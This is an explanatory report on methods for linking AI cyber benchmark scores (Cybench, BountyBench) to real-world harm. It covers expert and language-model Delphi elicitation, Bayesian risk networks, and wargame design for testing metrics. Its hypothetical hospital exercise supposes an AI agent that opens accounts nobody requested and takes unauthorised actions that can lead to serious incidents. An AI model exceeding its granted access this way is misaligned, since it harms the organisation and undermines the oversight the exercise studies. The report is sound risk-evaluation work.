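The researchers screened 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them because they used multiple-choice questions or a language model as the grader. For the first set of results, they used Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which the researchers rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards, and a system has to detect, exploit or patch them. The researchers used only the detection tasks, which are the hardest.

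The researchers generally tied factors involving cryptography or the creative use of tools to Cybench, and factors involving exploitation or working company systems to BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people), and they found no suitable one that did, so they assumed that ability on the Cybench and BountyBench tasks would give some indication of ability elsewhere. Sometimes the task was far removed from what the experts were estimating. For the size of ransoms, for example, experts had to say how much a victim would pay if the gang's AI could solve a particular Cybench puzzle.

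None of the five criteria measures whether scores predict harm. Relevance comes closest, but it is a judgement about resemblance. Fixed scoring and ranked tasks mainly make a benchmark convenient for elicitation, because researchers can tell an expert that the attackers' AI solves a certain task and all easier ones. Good tests of other skills may fail the criteria because they lack these features. For instance, a trial in which people judge a model's phishing emails has no natural ranking of tasks.

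Real systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty either, so the researchers had to convert each score into a single hardest task. On BountyBench, the best system they knew of, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, had detected five vulnerabilities. These ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. A language model had largely produced the ranking, and an expert had partly checked it. The five ranks add up to 113. The ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers credited the system with the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, plus three much harder ones. The estimates therefore describe attackers with a rather different AI system from the one tested.

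The conversion is even coarser for the human experts, who judged only five tasks on each benchmark. For BountyBench, the researchers used a flaw in a program called LibreChat as the nearest task below the 14th. The paper gives that task's rank as 13 in one place and 16 in another. If 16 is right, the human estimates for current AI come from a task that is harder than the study's own rule allows.

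### What the experts disagreed about

In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, see each other's, and revise their own. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The study covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small and medium companies. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 sets of numbers. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. After the first round, the experts discussed their reasons in an online workshop facilitated by superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). The experts then estimated again on their own.

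The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 1. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI in question became more capable.

If all the experts have the same information, one whose best guess is far from the others' has reason to give a wide range. The researchers checked this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of the guesses from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts were hardly less certain when their guesses were far from the average. This tests consistency, and all nine experts could still be wrong. Some answers also suggested fatigue or confusion, which is understandable with 50 sets to fill in. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline, which would mean that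 AI hindered the gang, and another gave the same estimate for every level of capability.

The experts' reasons may be more useful for choosing metrics than their estimates. On the number of attackers, some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware group isn't technical. LockBit, one such group, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin, and a gang without a known name can't make a credible threat. On attempts per attacker, the experts agreed that AI could automate the slow technical work, but some doubted that gangs would want the attention that many more attacks would bring. On gaining higher privileges, several thought the outcome depended more on how the victim had set up its defences. If these experts are right, a benchmark is the wrong metric for some of these factors, and the number of new groups posting victims' data, or the share of small companies with a basic misconfiguration,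 might be better.

The study also produced a possible test for indicators. Estimates of AI's help rose more steeply from the easiest to the hardest task on BountyBench than on Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest that if estimates stay low across all of a benchmark's tasks, the benchmark may be unsuitable or its tasks may cover too narrow a range. BountyBench might therefore be more relevant than Cybench, although the five tasks chosen from it may just have spanned a wider range of difficulty. In either case, a steep rise reflects experts' belief that a benchmark matters, and confirming that belief would require data on outcomes.

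### Language models in place of experts

Nine scenarios require thousands of estimates, far more than any panel would provide. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert looked through the results for implausible values.

They also ran the model on the scenario the nine humans had covered. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiply, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was larger, in places more than ten times the model's. The model's five personas agreed with each other more than the humans did. The personas sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, although the prompt stated that it could do everything the weaker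 one could.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) examined this use of language models more closely. (Fritz is also one of the SaferAI study's many co-authors.) They first tested whether the models could estimate something with a known answer. They hid one AI system's benchmark result, showed the panel the other systems' results, and asked for the missing result. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, estimates from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the other results was off by 12 to 20. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation between estimates and true results turned negative on two of the three benchmarks.

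The language models can predict scores from information about which AI systems are stronger, but SaferAI's study requires knowledge of how scores relate to crime. Lorenz and Fritz state clearly that the test is a proxy, which a good estimator must pass but a bad one might pass too.

In a rerun of SaferAI's human study with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the panels' probabilities were again close to the human medians, but their counts differed. From a baseline of 10 attackers, the median human estimate rose to 30 once AI could solve the hardest tasks, compared with 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Claude Opus 4.1. All the panels gave similar accounts of what holds attackers back, including limited room in criminal groups and pressure from the police, but they disagreed about how much those limits would still matter.

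Lorenz and Fritz also found that estimates depended more on the underlying model than on the persona. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After each panel saw a summary of its members' views, the differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five personas that all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 will therefore tend to agree for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so the spread in SaferAI's eight simulated scenarios probably understates the real uncertainty.

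The rerun also uncovered a fault in the questionnaire. Its sheet on ransoms listed an average payment of $550,000 and, separately, a 30% chance that a victim pays. The sheet didn't make clear whether to estimate the average payment among victims who pay or the average over all successful attacks, which is 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. The humans estimated the first, as intended, but four of the five simulated experts on each model estimated the second. The two readings differ by a factor of 3.3, which is much larger than the effect the question was meant to measure. Between the weakest and the strongest AI, the human median rose only from $550,000 to $750,000, a factor of 1.4.

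In the Claude Opus panel, discussion made this error worse. The one persona that had read the question correctly saw that its estimate was an outlier and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000. Delphi studies are based on the assumption that experts who move towards the group are usually moving towards the truth, but this assumption fails when most of the group share a mistake.

When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, all the simulated experts' initial estimates were within 6% of $550,000. Running SaferAI's questionnaire on GPT-5.1 took them about eleven minutes and cost $11. Even if the resulting estimates are unreliable, this seems a good way to find badly worded questions before nine specialists spend weeks on them.

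### Seven scenarios out of nine

Murray and colleagues estimate that losses with AI at its October 2025 level would exceed the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. They estimate that losses would be considerably higher still if AI could reliably solve all the tasks they used. Neither amateurs nor state hackers consistently gain more from AI, and the paired scenarios do not clearly show that AI helps ransomware gangs move up to attacking larger companies.

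The count of seven is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers had left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, and because language models supplied the estimates for eight of the nine. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, which depends heavily on social engineering, the skill for which the researchers had no benchmark. The language model's estimate for that scenario rested mostly on general knowledge that AI writes convincing emails. That may well be true, but it doesn't help an evaluator judge the value of a Cybench score.

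In the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated losses fell. The language model's stated reason was that current AI would get in a skilled attacker's way, which is possible. But Murray and colleagues found a second cause in how the language model's estimates expressed uncertainty. Under the PERT distribution, the mean is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are the lowest and highest possible values and *m* is the best guess. In an invented example, the baseline damage has a best guess of $20 million and a range of $10 million to $130 million, so its mean is $36.7 million. If the estimator then keeps the same best guess but narrows the range to between $10 million and $30 million, the mean falls by almost half, to $20 million.

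The researchers divide the increase in losses among the separate factors. The factors multiply, so each one's contribution is the logarithm of the number by which AI multiplies it. If AI doubled the number of attackers and quadrupled the chance of success, losses would rise eightfold, with a third of the rise attributed to the number of attackers and two-thirds to the chance of success. No factor contributed the most in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. Among the tactics, AI helped most with initial access, execution (running malicious code on the victim's machines) and impact (the final damaging act), though this also varied by scenario.

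They also calculated how much the distribution of losses would change if one factor were known exactly, which is close to working out what to measure next. The four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so no single measurement would resolve much of it. An evaluator who can fund only one more test therefore can't tell from this result which to choose.

The models can't give any weight to metrics of how well safeguards resist misuse or how defenders respond, though both kinds are promising. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, and they leave out any response by defenders. They propose to add both factors later, representing safeguards with a simple multiplier for the probability that an attacker gets past them.

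The researchers describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think comparisons and directions can already help people set priorities. Comparisons depend on the same estimates, though, and in the espionage scenario the language model's narrow ranges exaggerated the fall in losses. For now, it is safer to use the numbers to show experts exactly where they disagree, which is the researchers' stated reason for publishing them.

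### When the benchmark runs out

The study's setting for current AI is now a year old. For Cybench, it is based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had solved about 20%. At that pace, few tasks would have remained unsolved by early 2026, and the best models of October 2026 have very probably solved nearly all of them. Progress on BountyBench is harder to judge because nobody had added newer models to its public leaderboard as of December 2025, when o3 still ranked first on detection with 12.5%. That score reflects the AI of spring 2025, not the present state of the art.

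BountyBench is also closer to saturation on some of its scores than on others. According to the figures that Lorenz and Fritz collected, the system that detected 12.5% of the vulnerabilities could exploit 47.5% and patch 90%, so the patching score was nearly saturated when the benchmark was new.

In SaferAI's mapping, the estimated loss stops rising once a system solves the hardest task. A system that can barely solve that task gets the same estimate as one that can also break into power stations. If risk keeps rising with capability, the estimate for the hardest task is a lower bound for every stronger system. It is also the least certain estimate in the model. The human experts' estimates had the widest spread and the longest upper tail for this task, because the experts were imagining an AI that none of them had seen.

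The researchers would then need a harder benchmark and a new set of estimates for it. A round with human experts takes weeks or months, and the leading score on Cybench nearly tripled in about eight months. Language models could redo the estimates in an afternoon, but they are least reliable where they have to extrapolate furthest. In the rerun of SaferAI's study, the simulated panels followed the human medians closely for weak AI but diverged for strong AI. When Lorenz and Fritz reproduced a study of rising sea levels, the panels likewise diverged for distant dates.

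### Smaller and larger questions

SaferAI's first attempt, published in March 2025, linked a single benchmark to a single risk factor. As Lorenz and Fritz describe it, the researchers told experts that a person has a 25% chance of developing working malware without AI, and asked how that chance would change with an AI that could solve certain Cybench tasks. Unlike the later study, this one used two separate panels. Both panels' estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks, but the second panel's were consistently lower, by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Gaps of this size would multiply in a model with ten such factors.

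Other forecasters estimate the final harm directly. The Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts of biological risk conditional on what AI can do. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe similar work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead. Righetti and Halstead estimate, for example, how much more likely an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza.

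A question of this kind requires one estimate instead of 50, and nobody has to assume that ten factors are independent. It also starts from a better metric, because the result of a trial with undergraduates is much closer to the feared event than a quiz score is, which leaves the forecaster less to infer. The drawback is that a single number doesn't show the reasoning behind it. If two forecasters give 0.1% and 1%, they may disagree about how many people want to cause an epidemic, how many would succeed, or how far the disease would spread, and settling each disagreement requires different evidence. With ransomware, experts could at least discover that they disagreed about recruitment.

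### Thresholds from a network of probabilities

The SaferAI models are Bayesian networks. Each variable is a node with a probability for each of its possible states, and arrows show which variables influence which. New evidence about one node updates the probabilities of the others. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing thresholds on these networks. Evaluations, reports of attacks and expert opinion would feed the lower nodes, and a final node would give the probabilities that risk is low, medium, high or intolerable.

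They object to existing thresholds partly because these treat a model just short of a defined capability as safe. They also object that many companies compare a new model with earlier AI, so each model may add only a little to the one before while the total increase becomes large. SaferAI's baseline avoids this because it describes attacks in which AI gives no real help. A few companies have proposed numerical thresholds. Magic, a developer of coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack. OpenAI's first framework suggested a twofold time saving on key tasks, but the company later dropped this figure for unknown reasons. Such figures would fit easily into a network, since cheaper and faster attacks mean more attempts.

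A network can also combine expert opinion with data. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary cases, with more cases the more confident the expert is. Suppose an expert puts the chance that AI-written malware evades a certain defence at 10%, with a weight of 20 cases, which counts as 2 successes in 20. If testers then observe 9 successes in 30 real trials, the combined estimate is 11 in 50, or 22%. With 300 trials at the same success rate, the expert's opinion would barely change the result. For most factors in a cyberattack, nobody has even 30 trials, so the estimate depends heavily on the weight given to the expert.

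Jackson and colleagues expect one benefit of networks to be reasoning backwards from an observed attack to its likely causes. SaferAI's networks can't do this in general. To keep the number of questions manageable, Murray and colleagues elicited only the estimates they needed for the overall chance of success. They note that the network therefore can't give the chance of success at one tactic given success at another. The fuller analysis would require many more estimates. Jackson and colleagues expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions. They add that even a perfect network wouldn't settle how much risk is intolerable, which is for society to decide.

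### Checking a model without outcomes

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and seeing how its results change. It needs no record of real attacks. If one test remains the best choice at both ends of every expert's range, evaluators can use it without settling the experts' disagreement. If the ranking of tests changes somewhere inside the range, they know which disagreement to look into first. The earlier example of a gang with a second route to its money was a small sensitivity analysis. Changing the wording of a question is a similar check, which revealed the confusion over ransoms.

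Varying the numbers in the model can't reveal an error that all the inputs share. If every expert overestimates the damage from an attack by a factor of ten, the total is ten times too high, but every comparison between metrics stays the same. Varying the numbers also can't reveal a step that is missing from the model.

Jackson and colleagues accept that nobody has outcome data for intolerable risks, and recommend borrowing tests of validity from psychology, where researchers also measure things they can't observe. Specialists can already judge whether the network's structure matches what is known about how attacks unfold, whether it covers the whole domain, and whether it measures what it should, although they may share the assumptions of those who built it. Another proposed test is whether the network's results agree with other signs of risk, such as the results of red-teaming, in which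 testers play the attacker. But Jackson and colleagues also list red-teaming among the network's inputs, so some agreement is guaranteed unless the builders keep some results back. Only the last test, whether the network would have predicted incidents that later occurred, requires outcome data.

In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues make a fair case for numerical estimates. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses stay flat, people can investigate why the prediction was wrong.

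### Why correlated parameters matter

Uncertain factors in a risk model tend to rise and fall together. An AI that is better than expected at getting into networks will probably also be better than expected at moving through them, and an expert who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next. This correlation affects the result even when each estimate is right. Suppose two steps each have a success rate of either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability. If the rates vary independently, the average chance of completing both steps is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they are always both high or both low, it is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13, which is 44% higher.

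The number of pairs that may be correlated grows faster than the number of parameters. With *n* parameters there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five parameters form 10 pairs and ten parameters form 45. Correlations have a large effect on the spread of the product. The table shows the uncertainty of the product when each factor is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale).

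| Parameters | Pairs | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 in every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | Factor of 4.7 | Factor of 15 |
| 10 | 45 | Factor of 9 | Factor of 171 |

The errors in ten independent factors partly cancel, so the total is known to within about a factor of nine. But if the factors are moderately correlated, the errors mostly add up, and the numerical estimate is close to useless.

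Murray and colleagues partly address this. Their simulation draws all the factors in a run from the same expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimates are not mixed with an optimistic one's. Making every factor depend on a benchmark score also captures some of what the steps have in common. But once the expert and the score are fixed, the draws for different factors appear to be independent, so the model may still understate how far one expert's errors go in the same direction.

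Asking experts for 45 correlations on top of everything else isn't realistic, and neither is making each factor depend on several benchmarks at once. Two benchmarks with five levels each have 25 combinations, which would raise the ransomware scenario's 50 sets of estimates to 250. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a hidden variable between the benchmarks and the factors. If a single variable, such as general hacking skill, explained most of the correlation among ten factors, the analyst would need ten links to it instead of 45 correlations.

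The number of metrics worth having also depends on whether such a variable exists. If general skill drives most of the factors, a second benchmark adds little to one good measure of that skill, but if the factors vary separately, each may need its own test. Experiments by Lorenz and Fritz provide a little evidence for the first view. Most of the improvement in predicting a system's score came from learning which system it was, and descriptions of the benchmark alone barely helped. Those scores were on technical tasks, though, and a criminal group's willingness to admit new members is unlikely to depend on the same variable.

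## How an exercise would have to be designed to test a metric

In an elicitation, experts say what a benchmark score implies about harm. An exercise instead shows people the score and requires them to make a decision, so a researcher can see whether the score affects what they do. This provides evidence about decisions, but drawing conclusions about harm from it is much harder.

### The parts of an exercise

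Suppose a hospital is considering whether to let an AI agent administer its computers, and a researcher designs an exercise to find out which measurement of the agent would help the managers most. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) sets out steps for designing games that are meant to answer a question. The designers write the question down, work out how they will use the results, and identify the variables that matter. They then choose the data they need before writing the scenario.

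The designers then assign roles. Some players are the hospital's managers, others may be criminals trying to exploit the agent, and a control team runs the game without taking a side. The starting scenario describes what the agent can reach, who supervises it and why the hospital wants it. During play, the control team introduces new information (injects), such as a report that the agent has opened an account nobody requested. A researcher who wants to compare games has to use the same injects at the same points in each, which limits how far the players' decisions can change the story.

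The game is played in turns. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a role-play game about AI in which each turn covers one or two years and play usually lasts four to eight turns. In a hospital game, a turn might be a week. After each turn, an adjudicator decides what the players' actions led to, and the next turn starts from there.

The researcher also has to plan how to record what each player had seen at each point, what they asked for, what they chose and why. In the debrief, players explain their decisions and can challenge the adjudicator's. Avin and colleagues ask participants to write down any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved an action, partly to expose the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge.

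A small mistake in running the game can produce a false result. Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022), in *War Gaming Research Forum*, report a case from the Cold War games studied by the political scientist Reid Pauly. A team playing the Soviet Union drafted a nuclear strike order as a contingency, and the game went on to nuclear use although the players never had the chance to give the order. One participant at the forum remarked that drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. A researcher who only counted strikes would have recorded a decision the players may not have made. Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, calls defects that corrupt a game's causes and effects "game artifacts".

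### What players can discover in each kind of exercise

In a seminar game, experts discuss a scenario, decide what to do and then face the consequences. Without consequences it is only a meeting, which Rubel notes insiders call a BOGSAT ("Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table"). He adopts a definition of a game from Peter Perla, a leading writer on the subject, under which the players' decisions must affect the course of events and be affected by it.

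In a matrix game, players have to argue that their actions would succeed. Someone playing a criminal might give several reasons why a password stolen from the agent will open the pharmacy system. Other players give reasons why it won't, and after a short discussion the umpire settles the matter.

Besides choosing a format, such as a seminar or matrix game, designers have to choose how strictly rules determine the results. Under free adjudication, experts decide the results using their own judgement. Under rigid adjudication, tables, dice or software determine the results, and under semi-rigid adjudication an expert can overrule them. The Prussian army, which introduced modern wargaming in the 1820s, tried to create rigid rules for every engagement. According to *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm* (Hanley, 2017), semi-rigid and free adjudication became more popular as other armies adopted wargaming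 after Prussia's victories of 1866 and 1870.

| Kind of exercise | What players can discover | How repeatable it is |
|---|---|---|
| Seminar game | Information they lack, and disagreements about who should act | Low, because the discussion takes a different course each time |
| Matrix game | Actions and routes to harm that the designers had not foreseen | Low to moderate, because the procedure stays the same but the arguments differ |
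| Game with free adjudication | How opponents and events might respond to almost any action | Moderate at best, and only if the same adjudicators judge alike each time |
| Game with fixed rules | Which strategies work under those rules | High |

The more freedom players have to discover something, the harder it is to compare one game with the next. Players in a matrix game could think of the extortion gang's second route, the threat to publish, and try it. Under fixed rules they could do so only if the designers had thought of it first. But the results of a matrix game depend on who argued well, and most of the data are talk. Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap*, point out that researchers have to sort such talk into categories before they can analyse it, and different coders may categorise it differently.

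The UK Ministry of Defence states that wargames are not reproducible, because players given the same situation will choose differently. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie et al., 2018), which proposed large sets of game data for repeatable analysis, treats this variation as something to measure. The share of games that end a certain way can be stable even though single games vary, just as the share of heads is quite stable over a thousand coin tosses. To run dozens or even hundreds more games, researchers simplify the mechanics to a few variables (Rautenbach, *Play to prevent*, 2025).

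It makes sense to use both kinds of game to choose metrics, starting with a few seminar or matrix games. These can show which measurements people ask for and which routes to harm the analysts have missed. A simple game with fixed rules, repeated many times, can then compare the two or three most promising measurements. Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, complain that people often treat exploratory games as if they had tested something. A game played once has no comparison case, so nobody can tell whether the players would have decided differently without the measurement.

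### Which information changes decisions

An exercise can answer this question directly. Rubel observes that players in a game about military command really do receive reports, confer and give orders, although the fighting is simulated. Researchers can therefore treat data on those decisions as experimental data, provided that they handle information from the underlying simulation differently. Similarly, if hospital managers in a game argue over a benchmark score and then refuse the agent access, the argument and refusal really happened, although the break-in two turns later was simulated.

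To find out whether the score affects decisions, the researcher randomly gives some teams the score and others something else, and keeps all other conditions the same. Lakkaraju and colleagues stress that this comparison detects a change in behaviour but doesn't predict behaviour. If teams with the score refuse access 30 percentage points more often than the other teams, the score had an effect in the game, even if every team was more cautious than a real hospital would be.

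Whether the effect would also occur in a real hospital depends on the exercise's ecological validity, the degree to which people in a test behave as they do outside it. *Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) presents this as the main strength of wargames. As Tecott (2022) summarises the argument in *Article Review 157*, games are more immersive than surveys, players can resemble real decision-makers, and they interact with one another and face the consequences of their decisions. Tecott replies that being better than a survey may not be enough, because it is a large assumption that players behave as leaders would if their decisions could cause millions of deaths.

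This objection is weaker for a decision about deployment. Managers who approve software usually do so in a meeting room, after reading a summary, with no sense of catastrophe, and an exercise can reproduce those conditions closely. The choice of players matters more. Students might defer to a number that a head of security would question. Lakkaraju and colleagues reasonably treat the difference between experts and other players as something to test. Until someone tests it for this kind of decision, the safest choice is to recruit people who do the job.

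A measurement that changes decisions may still be a bad one. A low benchmark score might reassure managers even if it has nothing to do with how the agent will behave in a hospital. They might also ignore a dull number that would have helped them predict harm. A useful metric has to predict harm and affect what people do, and a game in which it affects decisions is not evidence that it predicts harm.

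### Why harm in a game follows the rules

Suppose a designer thinks that agents with high benchmark scores are more dangerous, so the adjudication table gives serious damage a 50% chance if the agent's score is high and a 10% chance if it is low. Half of the games use a high-scoring agent and half use a low-scoring one. A forecaster who ignores the score would give damage a 30% chance in every game, with an average squared error of 0.21. A forecaster who uses the score would give it a 50% or 10% chance, with an average squared error of 0.17. The difference, 0.04, is the score's value by the measure introduced at the start.

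But that value comes entirely from the table. If the designer had written 30% in both rows, the score would have been worthless. Swapping the rows would have made a high score a sign of safety, with the same value of 0.04. Running more games only gives a more precise estimate of two numbers the designer already knew. This is the circularity problem. If the adjudication makes harm rise with a metric, the metric will predict harm in the game.

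Free adjudication has the same problem, but it is harder to see. Even without a table, an umpire who has read that an agent scored 90% will probably let its attacks succeed more often, perhaps without noticing. Tecott says that adjudicators often work in a hurry and behind closed doors, with aims of their own, and sometimes push the game in the direction they prefer. In Goldblum and Reddie's worst case, adjudication produces the result that a sponsor wanted in order to justify a programme.

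The UK Ministry of Defence warns that adjudicators can distort an exercise by moderating extreme results. This can hide how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck. It would be especially damaging in a study of catastrophic harm, where the extreme results are the ones that matter.

Adjudication can also distort the evidence on decisions. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the usual methods become unreliable on novel problems with little data, both because adjudicators are in effect the dominant players and because the players' decisions are commonly treated as the game's main output. For example, if the umpire rules that high-scoring agents do damage in the first two turns, teams could pay more attention to the score in the third. The researcher would then conclude that managers find the score useful, when the umpire's rulings had taught them to use it. The researcher can avoid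 this by taking the main measurement before any adjudication.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to have independent adjudicators estimate the damage without seeing the agent's score on the metric. They might work from a description of what the agent and the players did. Two adjudicators should judge each game separately, so that the researcher can check whether they agree. The blinding will sometimes fail, because an agent that does something clever reveals its ability. Even when it works, a correlation between the score and the estimated damage shows only that the score agrees with specialists' opinions, though that is better than agreement with the designer's own table.

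The designers can also base their rules on outside data. According to the Ministry of Defence, the US Navy used live tests of air-attack accuracy between the world wars to improve the rules of its war college's games. For an AI agent, testers could build a copy of a hospital's network and count how often the agent breaks in. Nine successes in 30 trials would be compatible with a true rate of about 17% to 48%, so the designers should run the game with values from across that range and see whether the conclusion changes. Any link between the metric and success then comes from the trials, and the game adds only people's responses. Such trials often don't exist. Burns and colleagues report that speakers at the Naval War College forum found physical combat relatively easy to adjudicate but had trouble with the effects of cyber operations, and lacked any rules or tables for information operations.

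A third safeguard is to have opposing players who are free to find other routes to harm. William McCarty Little, a US naval officer, wrote in 1912 that the power of wargames lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room". Suppose the metric under test measures how well a model destroys backups, and the rules reward that skill. If the players acting as the gang ignore the backups and extort money by threatening to publish patient records, harm in the game no longer follows the metric, despite the rules. Because the umpire has to improvise the odds of the new route, the amount of harm means little, but analysts can add the route to their fault tree. The Ministry of Defence likewise says that a game can show that something is plausible but not that it is probable. One good route around a metric is a reason to doubt it, while a hundred games in which nobody finds one are much weaker evidence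 in its favour, because real criminals have more time and stronger motives than players do.

These precautions make the game less circular, but its harms are still simulated. Testing a metric against real harm requires outcomes from outside the game.

### An example design

Suppose the researchers want to know whether an AI agent's rate of unauthorised actions in testing or its score on a benchmark of computer skills helps hospital managers make better decisions about the agent. They collect records of 20 earlier trials in which organisations gave an agent administrator access, including ten in which the agent caused a serious incident within six months and ten in which it did not. Each record must include both measurements, taken before the trial began. The researchers remove the names so that players can't recognise an agent from the news.

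Each game has a team of four managers and one of the 20 agents. Every team reads the same description of the hospital, the planned access and the supervision. Each team also receives a sealed envelope, assigned at random, containing either the agent's benchmark score or its number of unauthorised actions per thousand tasks, along with the agent's rank among the 20 on that measure. Without the rank, few managers would know whether three unauthorised actions per thousand is a lot.

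After 45 minutes the team either grants the agent administrator access or withholds it, and writes down its estimate of the probability of a serious incident. No umpire has intervened by this point. The decision is correct if the team grants access to an agent that caused no incident in the real trial, or withholds it from one that did. If the researchers instead defined a correct decision as withholding access from agents that took many unauthorised actions, the exercise would be circular again.

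Half of the agents are harmless, so that information does not score better just because it frightens teams into refusing. A team alarmed by the word "unauthorised" might refuse every agent, but it would be right only half of the time. The scoring treats a needless refusal and an incident as equally bad, although a hospital might much prefer the refusal.

Play then continues for three turns against a team playing criminals, with adjudicators who haven't seen the envelope. Players can ask the control team for any information. The researchers use this part only for exploration. For example, if most teams ask how quickly someone could switch the agent off, that is a reason to consider measuring shutdown time.

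The researchers fix the analysis plan before the first game and leave a copy with someone outside the project. The plan covers the main outcome, the statistical test, the number of games, and how to treat a team that can't decide or guesses which agent it has. The Ministry of Defence gives an example of why this matters. The head of FMC, an American maker of armoured vehicles, disliked the result of a wargame about a merger he favoured, and the game was repeated several times with different assumptions, but the result stayed the same. On a question where results vary more by chance, he could have stopped as soon as one game agreed with him.

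### How many games it takes

Suppose teams with the benchmark score decide correctly 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and teams with the rate of unauthorised actions do so 75% of the time. The number of games needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates. The 1.96 corresponds to testing at the 5% level, which means accepting a one-in-twenty chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With *p₁* = 0.5 and *p₂* = 0.75, this gives 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0625, or about 55 games per group. Stricter versions of the test require a few more, up to about 66.

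| Rise in correct decisions | Games per group | Players in total, at four per team |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 3,080 |
| 50% to 65% | 167 | 1,336 |
| 50% to 75% | 55 | 440 |
| 50% to 90% | 17 | 136 |

With ten games per group, the same formula gives the researchers only about a 22% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 75%. One exercise, or even three or four, therefore can't show that one metric leads to better decisions than another unless the difference is very large.

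A total of 110 games is large but feasible. Lakkaraju and colleagues collected 44 plays of a board game about nuclear conflict at four events within four months, and about 500 of its online version by the time they published. Hospital managers are harder to recruit than people who like online games, which is a good reason to keep the part before the first decision short.

The 55 games in each group also have to be independent. Four decisions by one team count as fewer than four games, and so do the games of four teams that discuss the case with each other. Suppose five teams play at each session, all with the same kind of envelope, and the correlation between the results of teams at the same session is 0.1. The researchers then need 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many games, or 77 per group. Using both kinds of envelope at every session reduces this problem.

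The comparison doesn't show whether either measurement is better than none. To find that out, the researchers would need a third group of teams that receive only the description of the hospital. They could then estimate each metric's value as the reduction in the average squared error of the teams' written probabilities, compared with that group.

Running more games doesn't increase the number of agents. If all 110 teams had judged the same two agents, the researchers would have learned a good deal about managers but almost nothing about whether unauthorised actions predict incidents in general. Even 20 agents is a small sample. Anyone who has both measurements and the later outcomes for 20 agents can check which measurement predicted the incidents without any players. The players are needed to find out whether managers who have the better measurement use it.

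## What tabletop exercises and wargames about AI have found

Most organisers of AI exercises so far have wanted to prepare officials for a crisis or explore how competition over AI might unfold, rather than compare metrics. None of them gave different teams different metrics. Their exercises can still help in choosing what to measure, because people quickly notice what they don't know when they have to make a decision.

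### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, which Avin and colleagues described in 2020, is a role-play game about competition over AI. For its first two years it had almost no rules. At more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants, players chose their own roles and tried whatever actions they liked, and the facilitator decided what happened. In one game in Cambridge, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The final summary, set in 2035, reported that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which many researchers define as AI that can match people at any intellectual task. Sources' confidence in the system's safety ranged from 25% to 75%. A president would have needed a better way to assess the system before deciding anything.

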